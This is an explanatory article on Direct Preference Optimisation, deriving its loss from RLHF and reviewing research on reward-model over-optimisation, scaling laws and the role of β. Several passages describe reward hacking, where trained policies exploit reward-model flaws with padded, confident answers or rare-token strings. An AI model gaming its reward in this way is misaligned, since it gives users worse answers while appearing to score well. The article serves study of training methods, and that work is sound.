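# Direct Preference Optimisation: how it works, how it scales, and how it overfits

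## Background: training on human preferences, and two kinds of scaling law

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT. RLHF first trains a reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well. DPO drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgements.

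Researchers have measured how RLHF first improves a model and then, with too much training, makes it worse. They fitted formulas to these results and called the formulas scaling laws. Whether DPO follows the same laws depends on what "scaling law" means, and on whether a DPO model gets worse for the same reason as an RLHF model or just overfits its training data.

### From predicting text to comparing responses

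A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, for example, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. After that it answers "Paris". Imitation is limited because each example shows the model one acceptable answer but not which answers would be worse.

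Preference training adds comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Given two summaries of a news story, an annotator might choose the one that keeps the main point over the one that gets a date wrong. The annotator may be a person or another language model. Annotators don't need a shared scale to compare responses. Marks out of ten would hold more detail, but Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that different experts give inconsistent marks to similar responses.

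InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and, by Lambert's count, about a million preference pairs. No influential model relied on DPO until late 2023, when developers found that it needed smaller training steps than they had been using. By 2026 preference training had become one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and methods for merging specialist models into one.

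### Turning comparisons into scores

A label gives an order, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The standard link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the chance of someone preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

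Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

This is an idealisation, because one score per response cannot represent groups of people who consistently want different things. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this weakness among the problems with preference data.

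To build a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the rejected response scores 1 point higher. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Once trained, the reward model can score a single response on its own, which is necessary for the next stage.

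### Trading reward against drift

In reinforcement learning the word for the model under training is *policy*: a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of responses the policy generates. The right-hand term penalises drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely while limiting the size of each update.

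*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating RLHF as SFT with a different loss, because the policy trains on text it samples itself, and that text changes as the policy does. The reward model then has to score responses less and less like the ones it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty on drift, which keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

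KL divergence, the measure of drift, is easiest to see with a prompt that has only two possible responses, A and B. Say the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and training moves the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. For each response, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and weight it by the new probability:

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

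A nat is simply the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With no change in the probabilities the sum is zero.

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the move to 90/10 raises the average score by 0.4. At β = 1 the penalty for drift is 0.37, so the net gain is only 0.03. A smaller move, to 73/27, raises the score by 0.23 with a penalty of 0.11, so its net gain is larger, at 0.12. At β = 0.1 the penalties are ten times smaller, and the move to 90/10 has a much larger net gain than the move to 73/27.

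The measure is asymmetric, and it grows fast when the policy favours a response that had a low probability under the reference model. If the reference model had given B just 1%, and training raised B to 50%, the measure would be about 1.6 nats. For real text there are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the log-ratios.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plot their results against the square root of the KL divergence, written *d*. In the 90/10 example, *d* is about 0.61. They also caution against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation two different algorithms have done. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, and some small, well-aimed changes alter behaviour a great deal. This caution applies to any comparison of DPO with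 RLHF at equal KL divergence.

### Over-optimisation and overfitting

A reward model estimates what people prefer, so its score is a proxy for quality. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, cited in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF, the regularity is the correlation between score and quality. Training that raises the score also improves the responses at first, but past some point the responses get worse as the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that trigger a quirk in the reward model.

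Detecting overoptimisation requires a second, better score that training does not optimise, called the gold reward. Human judgement would be ideal, but a study of this kind needs a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. It labelled the pairs used to train other reward models, most of them much smaller. This let the researchers track proxy and gold reward together during training.

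A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training pairs that do not carry over to new prompts or responses. The standard check is to hold some pairs out of training and see whether accuracy on them falls while accuracy on the training pairs rises. Both accuracies measure the same task, as Lambert notes, whereas in over-optimisation the task itself is slightly wrong.

Suppose annotators are biased towards long responses. A reward model that has learned this bias will predict held-out labels well, because the same annotators produced them, so testing for overfitting on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to pad every response. The reward model's scores rise as much on new prompts as on old ones, but readers get worse answers.

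The two problems are linked, since an overfitted reward model is also a worse proxy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) aims to reduce both, and part of its analysis covers a simplified case with a fixed list of possible responses. In that case, if the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy according to the proxy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, so one badly overrated response is enough to ruin the policy.

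Real training runs can be hard to classify for the same reason. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Errors specific to one reward model can explain this gap more easily than a bias shared by the annotators, which would be present in both halves. The policy appears over-optimised, but the cause is closer to overfitting.

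RLHF lets a developer test the reward model on held-out pairs, freeze it, and only then decide how hard to optimise the policy against it. DPO trains one network in one run. It scores a response by the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's, and the logarithm of this ratio times β is the *implicit reward*. Because the score depends on the policy's own probabilities, fitting the pairs more closely also moves the policy.

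Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) study DPO and two close relatives in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They conclude that the policy's behaviour on unfamiliar responses cannot be separated from the implicit reward's. They concede that reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward model, is not well defined for such methods. They describe overfitting as the form over-optimisation takes in supervised learning, and they use both terms for the same experiments.

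So a drop in quality during DPO does not by itself show what went wrong. We can partly separate the possible causes by measuring how well the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs and how an outside judge rates responses newly sampled from the policy. Ordinary overfitting to the pairs is a good explanation if both measurements get worse together, but a poor one if only the responses get worse.

### Two meanings of "scaling law"

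In most of machine learning, a scaling law, or more exactly a *resource scaling law*, is a formula that predicts a model's quality from its number of parameters, its amount of training data or the computing power spent on it. Researchers fit one by training many models of different sizes, or on different amounts of data, and comparing the results. Developers use these laws to decide whether a bigger model or more data is worth the money.

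Gao and colleagues use "scaling law" differently, to mean a formula for gold reward as a function of *d*, the drift from the starting point, with the model and dataset held fixed. Plotting the formula gives an *over-optimisation curve*, which is useful for deciding when to stop optimising.

In RLHF the two meanings are connected because the coefficients of the over-optimisation curve change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so measurements on small reward models help predict the curve for a larger one. This connection may not hold for DPO, which has no separate reward model. Scaling up DPO means using a larger policy, which also serves as its own reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues put "scaling laws" in the title of their 2024 paper, they mainly meant the over-optimisation curve. Fitting such a curve to DPO would not show that its results improve predictably with more parameters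 or more preference pairs.

DPO could show either kind of scaling law without the other. Suppose three models of increasing size are scored by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative. Each model's win rate might rise and then fall smoothly as the model drifts from its starting point, but the peaks might be 60%, 52% and 65%. Each run would then follow an over-optimisation curve, but no resource scaling law would connect them. Alternatively, the best win rate might rise by a steady amount with every doubling of the data, while quality within each run levelled off and never fell, however far the policy drifted. A resource scaling law would then hold without the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

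## How DPO removes the separate reward model

RLHF fits a reward model to preference pairs, then uses it to train a policy. The second step has an exact mathematical solution, but nobody can compute it directly for a language model. DPO rearranges that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so fitting the reward to the pairs also trains the policy. Rafailov and colleagues published the derivation in 2023, and Lambert labels every line of the algebra in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF.

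### The best policy for a known reward

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose that the reward $r$ is known. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios over the policy's own responses, so the two terms of the RLHF objective fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. The reward then moves inside the logarithm, because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$:

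$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products added up to 1 over all responses, they would form a probability distribution and the whole expression would be a KL divergence. They don't, so the next move is to divide them by their sum:

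$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is the rescaled distribution itself:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

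In the earlier two-response example, the reference model gives A and B 50% each, and A scores 1 point higher. At β = 1, the formula multiplies A's weight by $e$, about 2.72, relative to B's, and rescaling gives 73% for A and 27% for B. No other split does better, which is why 73/27 beat 90/10. At β = 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and B's probability is close to zero.

This result is older than DPO. On its own it doesn't help much, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. For responses of only 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about $10^{94}$ terms. PPO avoids the sum by working from sampled responses.

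### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward still contains the intractable sum $Z(x)$, but this sum depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. This leaves β times the margin, which is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's.

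The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^{*}$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for its parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, exactly as for a reward model. The loss is therefore the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

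Training averages this over all the pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward can be written as β times a log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and the policy can be any distribution. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. Among the rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one has $Z(x) = 1$, and it equals β times the log-ratio of some policy. DPO fixes the constant that an ordinary reward model leaves free, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

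### One pair in numbers

The loss for a pair of responses uses four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model. Each is the sum of the response's token log-probabilities, so computing the loss requires no sampling.

Suppose that training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 0.5 and lowered the rejected response's by 1.5. Multiplying these changes by β = 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.05 and −0.15, a gap of 0.2. The logistic function turns this gap into a 55% chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response, and the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Before training, both rewards were zero, so the predicted chance was 50% and the loss was about 0.69.

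So the policy has made the chosen response 1.6 times as likely as before and the rejected one less than a quarter as likely, yet the predicted preference has risen only from 50% to 55%. Reaching 95% at this β would take a margin of about 29. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, two responses of 100 tokens each could produce that margin with an average shift of only 0.15 nats per token.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −5 would also give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.60, even though both responses would be less likely than before training.

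### The gradient

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m, \qquad \nabla_\theta m = \nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}$$

The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out of the second expression.

A step against this gradient raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected response's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the step. At β = 0.1, it is 0.88 for a margin of −20, 0.50 for a margin of zero, 0.45 for the worked pair and 0.12 for a margin of +20. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get the largest updates, and pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin get small ones. The factor never reaches zero at a finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss further.

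Rafailov and colleagues report that the weighting matters in practice, since a simpler version without it could make the language model degenerate. (The appendix to their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would favour pairs that are already in the right order. The main text has it right.)

"The wrong way round" here means relative to the reference model. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half, even if the reference model assigns the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the chosen one.

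### What DPO removes and what it keeps

RLHF with PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Liu and colleagues note that the critic alone adds computation and memory. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. It also generates no text during training, so it has no reinforcement learning loop to tune. Its training loop resembles SFT with two responses per prompt and a different loss.

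DPO replaces the reward network with the implicit reward but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reference model, which now has a larger role. The KL penalty no longer appears in the formula, so any pull towards the starting point comes through the log-ratios in the margin. PPO penalises drift on each response it samples, and some developers adjust the penalty during a run. DPO training never measures the KL divergence, and Lambert describes the final distance from the reference model as static, meaning that the dataset and β determine it in advance.

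The derivation leaves open where the preference pairs come from. In the original recipe, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt and people mark which one they prefer. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, whose responses come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference model if it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference model, so that the reference model is closer to the text in the pairs.

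### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, the policy, GPT-2-large, had to continue film reviews so that they came out positive, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. They then did 22 training runs across several methods, varying the strength of the constraint on drift, and measured the true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

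DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain the second result, so at least part of the gap came from how well PPO optimised. Gao and colleagues' caution about comparing methods at equal KL divergence applies less here, because both methods are meant to trade reward against KL divergence.

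In the summarisation task, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons with little tuning of β, and PPO won 57% at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). PPO got much worse at high temperatures, while DPO was steadier.

In a head-to-head comparison with PPO, human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concise summaries, but only 47% of the time when it just asked which summary was better. Changing the judge's instructions reversed the winner, so small gaps in win rate between DPO and PPO deserve little weight.

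Both summarisation models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in training. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%. This was early evidence, from one pair of models, that DPO can generalise to new kinds of text.

The third task was single-turn dialogue on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model, so this task had no proper PPO comparison. Instead, they compared DPO with a baseline that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did at least as well, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

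In the dialogue runs, DPO reached its best win rate quickly, and the win rate dipped slightly later in training. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the dip was a case of reward over-optimisation but left the question open. The win rate alone isn't enough to tell, because overfitting could also have caused the dip.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

The derivation proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under ideal conditions. Suppose that one score per response generates the preferences, as Bradley and Terry assumed, and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Suppose also that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, and that there are unlimited labels on enough pairs to link every response to every other. Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the true reward. The proof does not cover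 how the policy changes during training, or what it looks like when training stops early.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition: the reference model must not favour the rejected response too strongly. Their starting point is a rearrangement of the formula for the best policy:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_r\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

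If the chosen response's reward is 0.2 higher than the rejected one's and β is 0.1, the best policy raises the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 2 nats relative to the reference model. If the reference model assigns the rejected response 148 times the probability of the chosen one (5 nats), the best policy still assigns it 20 times the probability (3 nats). Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different things in such cases.

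That conclusion goes further than the algebra supports. The substitution behind the DPO loss uses only the change from the reference model, so it is valid whichever response the best policy makes more likely. They acknowledge that the policy that still makes the rejected response more likely is also the RLHF optimum. They are right that DPO's loss can fall steadily while the model remains more likely to write the rejected response. They propose adding a constraint that makes the chosen response the more likely one, which changes the goal of RLHF as well as that of DPO.

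### Preferences that no single score can represent

The Bradley–Terry assumption can fail even when people's preferences give a clear ranking. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. No set of scores reproduces these numbers. A 73% preference means a score gap of 1, so A should be 2 points above C, and annotators should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general test in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each preference would equal the gap between the two responses' scores. The test adds up the log-odds around a triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A). If scores exist, the sum is zero. In this example it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Their measure, the *triangle-curl*, is the average of the squared sum over random triples of responses.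 It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

If the three pairs are equally common in the data, DPO's best predictions in this example are about 66%, 66% and 80%. These still rank every pair correctly, and the extra loss is only about 0.01 nats per pair. A true cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, is worse. The best scores are then all equal, and the model learns nothing from the pairs.

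This matters for resource scaling laws because a larger network doesn't fix it. Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the best achievable loss with two terms, one that shrinks as the network grows and one proportional to the triangle-curl. They also prove a lower bound, so the second term can be a real floor if the scores are bounded and no preference is close to unanimous. They leave estimating the triangle-curl to future work, so the height of the floor for real preference data is unknown.

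RLHF has the same problem. A standard reward model also gives each response a single score and trains on the same logistic loss, so it has the same floor.

### Policies too limited to express the reward

The methods do differ when the policy cannot represent every distribution. The ideal derivation assumes it can, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

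The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. This policy can make A more likely only by making B, the best response, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, so DPO raises θ until the implicit reward gap between A and C matches the true gap of 1. At β = 10, that happens near θ = 0.1. The probability of A rises to 37% and that of B falls to 30%. The average reward drops to 1.97, which is lower than before training, even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data.

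RLHF with the same one-parameter policy and an accurate reward model would move the other way, to about θ = −0.05, and raise the average reward to 2.02. Exact RLHF can't end up with a lower average reward than it started with, because it can always keep the starting policy, which has zero KL divergence. DPO would also move in the right direction if the three comparisons were equally common. So when the policy is limited, DPO's optimum depends on which pairs are labelled.

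The example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The analysis covers large values of β, for which the policy stays near its starting point, and a model with billions of parameters is much less constrained than a one-parameter policy. It also assumes that RLHF has an accurate reward, whereas a real reward model has limits too. Gopalan and colleagues do have some practical evidence from training real language models. Their modified method, AuxDPO, which adds variables that give the implicit reward more freedom, agreed with held-out human preferences better than DPO did. The error from this failure should shrink as the policy becomes more flexible, unlike the triangle-curl floor.

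### What β does during training

Lambert gives the usual account of β, in which a large value keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small value lets it drift. In the worked pair, a margin of 20 means an 88% preference at β = 0.1 but only 55% at β = 0.01, so with the smaller β the policy has to move further from the reference model to express the same preference.

Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β has two roles, one of which is statistical. If λ is the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF and $s$ measures how noisy the annotators are, then β = λ/$s$. A strong penalty with noisy annotators can therefore give the same β as a weak penalty with consistent ones, and the DPO loss does not distinguish between the two cases. The textbook derivation sets $s$ to 1.

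β also multiplies the gradient. With plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient, a β ten times smaller makes the first update ten times smaller. Kruzhilov measured the initial gradients at four values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01 and found them proportional to β to within about 2%. A small β therefore requires a large margin and slows progress towards it.

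To work out where this leaves the policy, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair in effect stops once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some size τ. This threshold stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including noise in the updates, a shrinking learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β σ(−β$m$) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

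The gradient is largest at the start of training, when it equals β/2. If β is less than 2τ, the gradient starts below the threshold τ and the policy shouldn't move at all. As β increases beyond 2τ, the margin rises steeply, peaks at a β of about 4.6τ, and then declines.

Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a public preference dataset with plain gradient descent. The position of the peak implied a τ of about 0.0006. The table compares the formula at that τ with the average margin and KL divergence on held-out pairs.

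| β | Margin from the formula | Measured average margin | Measured KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.1, which Rafailov and colleagues used by default, the formula gives a margin of about 51.

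The measurements confirm the overall shape. Drift is greatest at an intermediate β, and lowering β from 0.0025 to 0.0005 reduces the KL divergence to about a twentieth of its value, whereas the usual account predicts a rise. The formula is less accurate on the details. It gives the maximum that a single pair could reach, and the measured averages are two to four times smaller. The policy also moved within the "no movement" zone, drifting further at β = 0.001 than at β = 0.02. Because τ came from the same runs, the match in shape is a consistency check rather than an independent prediction.

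These drifts are large. One nat per token is about 200 nats over a 200-token response, whereas the PPO runs in the 2023 sentiment experiment had targets of 3 to 12 nats over a whole continuation.

Most developers won't see this reversal, because they use adaptive optimisers. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. When β multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, the factor cancels. It stops cancelling only when the gradients are so small that they are comparable to the tiny constant AdamW uses to prevent division by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happens at a β of around 0.000001 to 0.00001, depending on the model, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Training runs with AdamW stayed close to the reference model at a β of 0.000001 or less, and a run at 0.001 learned normally. So the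 ordinary reading of β is roughly right within the usual range. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which rescales updates in a similar way.

Whichever optimiser is used, the loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 40 at β = 0.01 therefore gives the same loss as a margin of 20 at β = 0.02, although the first policy has moved twice as far by this measure. Kruzhilov trained two models on another dataset with these values of β, halving the learning rate for the second to compensate for its larger gradients. After the first pass through the data, their losses on held-out pairs stayed within 0.005 of each other. By the end of training, their KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison at β = 0.05 and 0.1, the KL divergences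 differed about tenfold. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the losses matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03 early in training.

DPO losses at different values of β therefore don't show which policy has drifted further, and β itself is an unreliable substitute for drift. Plotting DPO's quality against drift requires sampling responses and measuring the KL divergence directly. Kruzhilov suggests dividing the loss by β and shifting it to start at zero. This leaves the best policy unchanged, removes the leading factor of β from the gradient, and gives runs with different margins different losses. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the modified loss trained models about as well as standard DPO, as expected from a change that only rescales and shifts the loss.

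## The scaling laws found for RLHF with a reward model

People judge DPO mostly against RLHF results from experiments that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022. They found formulas for the effects of reward-model size and of the model's drift from its starting point, but not for the effect of more preference data. Other researchers have since proposed a formula for data and measured how much larger models gain.

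### Measuring quality with a second reward model

The experiments used GPT-3 models in the same setting as InstructGPT. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers took 100,000 pairs of responses and, in each pair, marked the response with the higher gold score as chosen. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. They scaled the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit equalled one standard deviation.

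The experiments used two methods to optimise against the reward model. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

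One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored it above the right answer, a sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

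### The two curves

As before, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *R* is the average gold reward. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the gains shrink.

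The researchers link the two coefficients to two kinds of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then also selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward. Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, so a fall must have another cause, such as responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. The researchers expect this second kind of error to account for most of *b*, though they didn't test the two errors separately.

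The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, so the evidence for them is how well they predict results. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, well. For reinforcement learning, they could only check whether a fit to the early part of a run predicted the rest. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it must be wrong for very small drifts. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

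The coefficients changed smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted reward models of every size and only *b* fell, so a developer only has to extrapolate *b* to a larger reward model.

### Where the peak lies

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, is zero:

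$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the peak is at a *d* of about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The table shows how the peak moves when *b* changes and *a* stays at 1. These values are illustrative, not measured.

| b | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
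|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |

Because *a*/*b* is in an exponent, lowering *b* by 25% moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats. A curve can therefore fit the early part of a run closely and still predict the wrong location for the peak.

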